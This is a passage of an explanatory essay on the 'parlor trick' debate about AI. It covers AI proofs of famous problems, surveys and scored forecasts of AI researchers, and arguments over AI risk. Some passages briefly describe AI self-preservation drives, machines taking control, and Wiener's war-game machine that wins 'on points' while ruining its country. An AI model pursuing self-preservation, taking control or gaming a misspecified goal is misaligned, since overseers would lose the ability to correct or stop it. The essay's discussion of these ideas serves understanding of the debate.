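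Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, offers a more hopeful comparison. Mathematicians have been both telescope and astronomer, and AI is separating the two jobs. On this view, an AI result can be meaningful before mathematicians explain it, just as a new telescope image can be before astronomers explain it.

De Toffoli and Duede ask whether people understand the proof, while the claim that AI lacks understanding is about the machine. If a mathematician wrote a correct proof in a private notation, her colleagues might complain for years that they couldn't follow it, but they would not dismiss it as a parlor trick.

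Their argument has more bearing on the claim about method. If mathematicians set the problem to gain insight, a proof that delivers none has bypassed what the task was meant to require. Tao made a similar point a week after his warning. He wrote that solving famous problems worked as an official goal because human mathematicians also explored and played while pursuing it. AI tools can now reach the goal directly, "at the cost of lessons learned". This is a good reason to stop measuring progress in mathematics by solved problems, but not to call the proof a trick, because Claude met the requirement that mathematicians had stated.

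### Aaronson's parrots

Aaronson's headline about the "stochastic parrots" that had apparently proved the Riemann hypothesis was a joke about the 2021 paper's description of language models. Some readers took it literally and accused him of demeaning the models, and he added a note saying how funny he found this. The joke implies that a system that only stitches words together "haphazardly" (the 2021 paper's word) could not have proved the hypothesis.

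That is a fair argument against "haphazardly", but the paper's other phrase, "without any reference to meaning", is harder to refute with a proof. Lean's kernel works only on the form of symbols, as Searle does in his Chinese room thought experiment, so it can verify a proof about primes without understanding what a prime is. A formal proof doesn't require connecting words to things, which Bender and Koller's octopus couldn't do. Success in formal mathematics is therefore unusually weak evidence about that kind of meaning.

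Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Weizenbaum's test of understanding was whether a program could draw valid conclusions, and by that test Claude understands number theory very well. Skeptics who deny this need a stricter standard, such as Searle's, which doesn't depend on performance. The 2026 results therefore don't affect his version of the claim that AI lacks understanding.

### Tao on cleverness and magic tricks

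In December 2025, before any of these results, Tao doubted that current tools could reach real general intelligence, but he thought "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality. He defined cleverness as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by more or less improvised means. These might include chance, brute force or tricks from the training data, and they work best when strict checks filter out the failures. The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* brought the idea to a wider audience.

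Tao thought this made the technology both impressive and disappointing. He compared it to a magic trick, because awe can fade or turn into technical respect once people learn how the trick is done. Turing and Weizenbaum had described the same loss of wonder, which is no better as evidence against intelligence here. Tao's comparison is more generous than the parlor-trick charge because he expected the tricks to work on a wide range of problems. He largely gave up the claim that AI's abilities are narrow, but kept a form of the claim that they rest on tricks.

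His description fits 2026 well. Models proposed proofs, and Lean rejected the bad ones. But the description doesn't provide a way to tell cleverness from intelligence. Human mathematicians also borrow tricks from papers, try things that fail and rely on colleagues to catch their mistakes. Showing that Claude's way of working differs in kind from theirs would require examining how it chose √*X* lifts, and nobody has traced that through the network.

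On November 20, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three results that Alpöge had announced that day, from most to least "digested", or absorbed by people. The first, on the equations for a fluid without friction, had a proof that people could read. The second, a stronger version of the Navier-Stokes result, had a clear strategy but still needed a properly written proof. Tao expected the third, the Riemann proof, to take some time to digest, but noted that mathematicians at least had a human author they could ask.

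## Surveys of researchers and the record of their forecasts

Marcus, Tao and Aaronson are well known, and their views may not be typical of the field. Several groups have surveyed AI researchers to find out how common each view is. A popular view isn't necessarily true, but many of the surveys also asked for forecasts with specific dates. Some of those dates have passed, and the accuracy of the forecasts is evidence for or against the claim about scope.

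### Could a language model understand?

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared. The results cover 327 researchers with at least two recent papers at the field's main conferences, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Asked to agree or disagree, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

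The other 49% made a strong form of the claim about understanding, since the statement covered any text-trained model that anyone might ever build. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from other data, such as images and sensor readings. About one respondent in six therefore seems to have shared Bender and Koller's objection that text alone lacks the link between words and things. The third who rejected both statements were closer to Searle. Only 36% thought that written tests could measure understanding, so some respondents believed that a text-trained model might understand but that no written test could show it.

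Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should. Many respondents complained about this, though no more than 5% called any of these questions ill-posed. Without a shared definition, two researchers who agreed about everything a model can do could have given opposite answers, as Levesque and Searle would about the man with the addition book. The even split combines disagreement about machines and about what "understand" means, and the survey can't separate the two.

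The survey overrepresented Americans, who made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's professional society. Of the American respondents, 61% agreed that a text-trained model could understand, compared with 31% of Europeans. Weighting Americans by their share of the membership would have lowered the overall figure from 51% to roughly 46%.

### Will current methods reach general intelligence?

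Only 17% of the same respondents thought that scaling up established techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP this century. On average, they had guessed that 47% would, the largest misjudgment in the survey. Evidently, far fewer people accepted Sutton's "bitter lesson" than its fame suggested.

Yet 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps toward AGI. Since 83% rejected the statement about scaling, at least 40% must have thought both that large models were real progress and that making them larger would not be enough. These respondents don't fit neatly into either camp, because they saw limits in existing methods but didn't dismiss the results as tricks.

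The most quoted figure on this question comes from a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. As O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), 76% of the AAAI report's 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only one route to AGI, though people sometimes cite the result as a vote against AGI itself. LeCun could have voted with the majority while expecting machines to match people by other means. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach, since one respondent might regard the turn to reinforcement learning and long reasoning as a continuation of existing methods and another as a new method.

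Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts whether they agreed with a broader statement, that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Twenty-seven percent agreed. He had e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written conference papers, and 111 (10%) replied. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. Industry was no more confident than academia, but the sample included only about 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers.

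All these answers are from before AI systems began solving famous mathematical problems in 2026, and some respondents have probably changed their minds.

### When do researchers expect human-level AI?

Researchers as a group were never as optimistic as Simon, who predicted in 1965 that machines would do any human work within 20 years. In a survey that the British AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973, most respondents thought that something like human-level intelligence was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

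The modern series of surveys began with Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), based on answers collected in 2012 and 2013. It asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave an even chance of this by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The computer scientist Toby Walsh noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI, and people who choose to work on general intelligence are likely to think it achievable. Walsh expected experts in other parts of AI and robotics to be more cautious, and in his own survey they were.

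Later surveys avoided this problem by inviting everyone who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first, from 2016. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, repeated it with nearly identical questions in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger round from the fall of 2023. All three surveys asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a higher bar for machines than Müller and Bostrom had set.

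| Survey | Year of answers | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040–2050 |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019 that also produced a forecast of 2060. Some of its respondents had taken part in 2016, and their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was so small that this could easily be chance.

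The common joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away has some truth in it. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions made since 1950 and found that more than a third put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years ahead. In surveys of researchers, however, the forecast date stayed near 2060 from 2016 to 2022, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 38. A year later, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared, the wait was 24 years.

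### How much the wording matters

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every task. This gap makes little sense, because a machine that can do every task a surgeon does can do a surgeon's job. Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the respondents asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded them of difficulties. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

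A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of the event happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. On the question about tasks, the first group's answers put the 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 is based on equal weighting of the two versions.

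*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the further choices needed to turn individual answers into one date. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2047, although two of the three think it will probably take longer.

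"Researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" is therefore a poor summary of the 2023 survey. A safer summary is that expectations moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, because they did so under both questions, with the date for occupations moving 48 years earlier.

### Estimates of risk

In the 2022 NLP survey, 36% of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed said they would have accepted a milder comparison. Others objected that machines don't make decisions at all, since people choose the training data and decide where to use the system. In the same survey, 51% thought a model trained on text could understand language, but the totals don't show how many respondents held both views, and it's possible that none did.

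Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist and to divide 100% probability among its possible long-run outcomes. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 38% of respondents gave it 10% or more.

They also asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% for future AI advances in general as the cause, and 10% for people's inability to control advanced AI. The second can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the 2022 survey produced the same two medians. Naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. Many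 respondents seem to have been expressing unease rather than reporting a calculation.

O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for probabilities gives a misleading picture of the field. In June and July 2024 they invited nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take a survey. The response rate was 7.6%, and they analyzed 4,260 responses. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", an open question, only 3% named a risk to humanity's existence, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. Another 4% named the closely related problem of keeping AI under control and in line with human values. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology.

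The 3% and the 38% are compatible, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The open question measures what researchers worry about most, while the earlier one measures how many take an extreme outcome seriously.

Answers to the open question also show that researchers who hold the parlor-trick view can worry that the public does not share it. About 5% of respondents were most concerned that the public misunderstands AI, and another 5% named hype. One wrote of people's inability "to recognize that current AI is not intelligent" and called current AI a collection of statistical methods. In the 2023 survey, 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

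Researchers' opinions on how fast AI should progress may have changed since 2023. That year, 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38% said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey from the fall of 2026 in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The comparison is rough because the 2023 survey did not offer stopping as a choice.

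With response rates this low, the views of people who don't reply could change the results a great deal. If 15% of those invited answer and 38% of them give a certain reply, the share among everyone invited could in theory be anything from 6% to 91%. The true share is very unlikely to be near either extreme, and a 15% response rate is normal for a large survey of experts. But people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about its dangers than people who think the subject is silly.

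### A tool or an agent

To find out why experts disagree so much about AI risk, Field asked them whether they agreed with nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. Experts who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution.

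This division doesn't match the one between skeptics and proponents. A researcher can expect AI to exceed human abilities in every field and still regard it as a tool, or expect it never to understand a word and still think it will be hard to stop. Field's totals show that a researcher's view of AI's prospects doesn't determine their view of its risks. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% must have agreed with both, perhaps because they were thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI.

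The survey by O'Donovan's group had a similar result. Tech Brew (2025) reports that respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favor fast development and to see more benefits than risks. In Field's sample, however, the safety researchers were both the most confident that existing methods could produce AGI and the most worried.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about concepts from AI safety research. He recommends explaining these concepts better, which might change some minds. But all his safety findings of this kind are correlations, and the lack of worry may have caused the lack of familiarity, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. His sample may also make the clusters look sharper than they are among AI experts generally, because most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program in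 Cambridge, to which he also belonged.

### Almost nobody expected the mathematics

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive can't be scored yet, but some narrower forecasts can. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The combined forecast gave an even chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. A December 2024 AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in September 2026.

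Benjamin Todd, who writes about the prospects for AGI, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. But he gave AI only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He explains that he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Even he held a mild version of the parlor-trick view, and it made his forecast badly wrong. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

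Forecasters also put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis too far in the future. As recently as July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus projected one in the 2040s, and just before Alpöge's announcement the date was still 2035. Mowshowitz notes that this comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters, because many don't update their numbers often. He thinks the true expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035 but nowhere near 2026. AI did no better than people. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked Claude for the chance of success within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

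### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd scored other predictions from the 18 months before October 2026. Some came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he had joined in August 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month and compares their forecasts with the public's. It also includes superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events.

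Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most of the panel's, and some were still far too low:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming contests | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
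| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd attributes some of his own errors to expecting scores to rise in equal steps. If a score that has gone from 2% to 4% keeps doubling, it reaches 64% after four more steps, while someone who adds two points each time expects only 12%. Scores can't double forever, since they stop at 100%, but the early part of the rise is very easy to underestimate.

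The results count against researchers who held the claim about scope and expected current methods to stall soon, but less so against those who doubted that success on tests would quickly transform the rest of life. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and he says there have been none. The share of work tasks done with AI's help reached 5.7% at the end of 2025, above the 4% most people expected but still small.

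Todd had a stake in finding that AI's critics were too cautious, though he reported his own failures openly. His forecasts are also mostly about benchmarks and revenue because these can be settled within 18 months, and nobody can score the claim about understanding this way.

### Proponents' misses

The best-known proponents of AI in the 1950s and 1960s expected far too much, and some of their successors still do. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest public predictions". Five had been settled by August 2026, and only one of them was right, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses were Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and two by company leaders, one that AI agents would join the workforce and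 the other that AI would write 90% of code.

Todd, by contrast, thinks the company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took between six and 18 months. The two assessments differ partly because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. It also has only five settled cases, chosen because they were high-profile, and such predictions tend to be extreme. A forecast that is off by many years is useless to someone deciding whether to retrain as a radiologist, but being a year late matters much less when the question is whether current methods can do something at all.

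*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, is a better test because its authors made many numerical predictions and graded them. It described AI taking over programming and then AI research, leading to machines far beyond human ability within about a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate that Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised to about 75% by July 2026. The scenario was too fast, but it came closer than most researchers' forecasts, and it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

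Simon's forecast about chess was 30 years too early because he had extrapolated from a few quick successes on small problems. Researchers in 2023 were more than 20 years too late about mathematics, perhaps because they assumed that problems which had defeated people for generations would take another generation to solve. Neither error helps predict whether the next forecast will be too early or too late. After the Riemann proof, the probability on prediction markets that someone will settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. P versus NP is the most famous open question in computer science. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but that the jump was an overreaction.

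## How the dispute shaped expectations of AI risk

Someone who expects human-level AI in 500 years has little reason to worry about controlling it. Many researchers who thought AI was mostly tricks therefore dismissed warnings about its dangers. But some of the earliest warnings came from people who had no impressive programs to point to, and others came from people who thought the programs were shallow.

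### From tricks to low risk

In 2015 a journalist asked Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, about the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng answered that he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he doesn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". People may have that problem in a few hundred years, but working on it now isn't productive. His reasoning had three steps:

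1. Today's systems work in a way that falls far short of human intelligence.
2. So human-level AI is a long way off.
3. So it is too early to work on its dangers.

Ng's evidence for the first step came from machine translation. Translation programs had trained on nearly all the world's parallel English and Chinese texts, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people. He inferred that people learn by a very different method and that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas.

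That was a reasonable inference, but new ideas can arrive quickly. Google's translation service switched to a neural network the next year, and the network design behind current LLMs appeared the year after that. Ng himself said he did not know whether the danger was hundreds or thousands of years off.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar argument in October 2016. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he called existing programs "narrow savants". His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could take an eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on it, and none scored above 60% on the multiple-choice questions. The best programs used shortcuts. A program could pick an iron bat as a better conductor than a plastic spoon or a wooden fork because "iron" and "electricity" often occur in the same documents. Etzioni concluded that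 human-level AI was at least 25 years away, and that existential risks were decades if not centuries away.

The science test was good evidence for the claim about method, but only as it applied to the programs of 2016. Three years later, a program from Etzioni's institute correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on such a test.

Etzioni had also polled fellows of the AAAI, and 80 replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. None expected success within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni told Scientific American that he had asked about a computer as smart as people. But the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had answered the poll, say the question was about superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people. A researcher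 who expected human-level AI in 20 years and superintelligence in 30 would then have answered "more than 25 years".

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dafoe and Russell objected mainly to Etzioni's conclusion that few experts saw a threat. Etzioni had based it on his view that 25 years was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and hadn't asked the experts whether they saw a threat. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" himself and was very worried. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should also ignore climate change. In his reply, Etzioni apologized for quoting an insult to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and said that claims about risk should rest on data, but he did not answer their main objection.

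The objection is right, because whether it's too early to start depends on both how far away human-level AI is and how long it will take to learn to control it. Researchers don't know either. If human-level AI is 40 years away and learning to control it takes 30, they have 10 years to begin.

Russell also thought the comparison with Mars was unfair, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable. In a passage quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), he suggests that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

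A better argument for waiting is that safety work done too early might not fit the machines that people eventually build. In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Littman said that proposing ways to control AGI was like trying "to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Researchers did spend years on the mathematics of idealized agents, and developers of LLMs have made little use of it. But in 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues, several of whom were concerned about long-term safety, published a method for training a program on people's judgments of which of two behaviors was better, and developers later used it to turn raw language models into chatbots. Littman's argument is therefore a good reason to expect that some early safety work will be wasted, but not a good reason to put off all of it.

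LeCun kept making the argument after ChatGPT appeared. When a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote in 2024 about the urgent need to control AI much smarter than people, LeCun replied that we first need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something "smarter than a house cat". Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reports the exchange. Cats understand the physical world better than LLMs do, but they can't write software, so they are the wrong standard if the danger comes from what a system can do with a computer.

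### Yampolskiy's list of objections

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected arguments against worrying about AI and sorted them into six categories. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, names 35 of them, besides a final entry for "other arguments":

| Category | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | 5 | It is too far off; there is no obvious path from current AI to AGI |
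| Technical | 13 | AI doesn't exist; AI can't generate novel plans; we can always turn it off |
| AI safety | 5 | Safety work can't be done today; AI can't be made safe |
| Ethical | 4 | A superintelligence would be benevolent; let the smarter beings win |
| Biased | 6 | Most AI researchers aren't worried; safety work slows research down |
| Miscellaneous | 2 | Regulation will prevent problems; the problem will solve itself |

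Only about half a dozen of these depend on thinking that AI is a trick or that AGI is far away. For example, someone can think a machine is very intelligent and still believe that we can always turn it off. So refuting the parlor-trick view would not refute most of the list.

Yampolskiy's list is useful, but his terms favor his own side. He defines skeptics as people who doubt the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community" and compares the more extreme ones to people who deny climate change. People usually join that community because they are worried about AI, so their agreement is weak evidence that the risk is real. He also notes that critics have accused safety researchers themselves of performing "parlor tricks".

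### Turing, Good and Wiener

People who believed in machine intelligence often worried about it long before there was any. In 1951, in the same talk in which he warned against "a gross form of cheating", Turing said thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They wouldn't die, he said, and they could talk to each other to sharpen their wits. At some stage, "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

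The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave an argument for this. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

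Good's argument doesn't show how fast an intelligence explosion would be, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. He thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a danger that doesn't require general intelligence. He imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing a war game. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may choose a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but destroys the country. Wiener compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who tells a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because it keeps obeying. The apprentice would be in the same danger whether or not the broom understood what "water" means.

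The profession didn't share these worries for most of the next half century. In 2009 the AAAI set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. In its conclusion, which Yampolskiy quotes, the panel expressed "overall skepticism" about both an intelligence explosion and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems.

### Did researchers defend AI by denying it could succeed?

Russell thought some of his colleagues had reversed their position. For decades, AI researchers had defended their goal against critics such as Dreyfus, who said digital computers could not reach it. When people began to ask what would happen if the field succeeded, some researchers answered that it would not succeed. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell quoted a 2016 report in which a panel of prominent researchers wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".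 He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

A panel member could answer that the sentence was about robots in movies, and it does begin by mentioning them. Researchers can also work toward a goal they think is distant, as cancer biologists do. The charge doesn't fit LeCun at all, since he is trying to build machines as intelligent as people and expects somebody to succeed.

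Each side also attributes the other's views to self-interest. Yampolskiy points out that AI researchers' careers depend on unobstructed AI development. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan makes the opposite accusation in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an October interview with Libération. He says that AI companies talk about saving humanity so that they will have an excuse when they miss their financial targets, and that young employees who resign over the danger like to feel important. Some of these accusations may be true of some people, but a researcher with a bad motive can still be right about the risk.

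### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that researchers who think it's too early to prepare won't be able to tell when the time has come, though they usually assume they will. He began with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people hesitate because they don't want to look foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

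Eliezer Yudkowsky thought there would be signs that advanced AI was approaching, but no clear signal that would make people agree it was near. One reason was that experts can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one.

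Another reason was that any impressive result might turn out to be a trick. Yudkowsky agreed with the skeptics on this. If a program did something impressive in 1974, he wrote, that was because the task could be done in "some cheap cheaty way". We don't know in advance which tasks allow cheating, so the first impressive tasks machines manage will tend to be those whose difficulty we most overestimated. People learned from Deep Blue mainly that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo a more serious sign because its methods were more general, but he admitted that anyone could say Go, too, was easier than people had thought.

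Skeptics usually explain an AI system's success as a trick. If they can say this of any success, and are often right, then no success will persuade everybody, which is a reason not to wait for one that does.

Yudkowsky also described a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers: a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and no program would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas. The second prediction seems to have only just held, since a model reached 90% in 2019. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panelists' confidence about the distant future didn't come from any model of progress.

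His argument doesn't show that AGI was near in 2017, and he said so. A reader who thought it was further off replied in the comments that seeing no strong AI was still weak evidence that none existed. The reader was right, and more generally, signs can be informative without convincing everyone. A government or company can act on a probability without waiting for an alarm.

Etzioni answered in 2020 by proposing "canaries", warning signs named after the birds that alerted miners to bad air. One was an AI that could work out for itself what it needed to learn and set up the problem. Another was an AI that could do the work of a doctor. He thought there was no need to worry until such an AI appeared, and that there would still be time to prepare afterward.

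Naming signs in advance is much better than saying only that AGI is far off, but the proposal depends on having enough time to prepare after the signs appear. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence …"*, agreed that these would be signs but asked why anyone should wait for them, since preparing might take many years. It compared Etzioni's plan to funding disease control only once a local epidemic has begun to spread, citing the new coronavirus as an example.

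### Dangerous tricks and manageable intelligence

AI systems can be dangerous even if they are just tricks. Weizenbaum thought ELIZA was shallow, but people's reactions to it frightened him. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* describes his break with colleagues who wanted to use such programs for psychotherapy, which he called "an obscene idea". In his 1976 book, he wrote that computers ought not to do certain tasks, even if they can. He argued that because nobody knew how to make computers wise, people should not give them tasks that demand wisdom. He also warned that speech recognition would make it much easier to monitor people's conversations.

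McCarthy, who expected far more of AI than Weizenbaum did, called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent". He said that using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people, but Weizenbaum thought that a cure would not make it right. The two also disagreed about what machines could do, but this part of their argument was about ethics.

Bender and Gebru's 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" also based its warnings on the limits of language models. It cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The mistake was dangerous because the translation was fluent, whereas gibberish would have shown the police that something was wrong.

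In 2023 Marcus signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, though he did not believe such models were close to AGI. He distinguished the risks of AGI from those of mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used. A skeptic who thinks a system doesn't understand its task has particular reason to be alarmed when a hospital or an army relies on it.

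In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve quickly and that their effects could eventually be as great as those of electricity. But they expect the effects to take decades, because organizations have to change how they work before they can use a new technology well. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, since owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. People now use AI for only a small share of work tasks, which fits this account.

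Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can still have little power to affect the world if people limit what it can reach, check its work and keep the means to stop it. They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing part of many jobs. Their argument doesn't depend on AI being stupid, which makes it better than Ng's now that AI has solved famous mathematical problems. But it requires people to maintain the controls, including at companies that are racing each other.

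| | Stresses serious harm | Expects harm to be distant or manageable |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubts that the AI of the day is truly intelligent** | Weizenbaum, Bender, Gebru, Marcus | Ng (2015), Etzioni (2016), LeCun |
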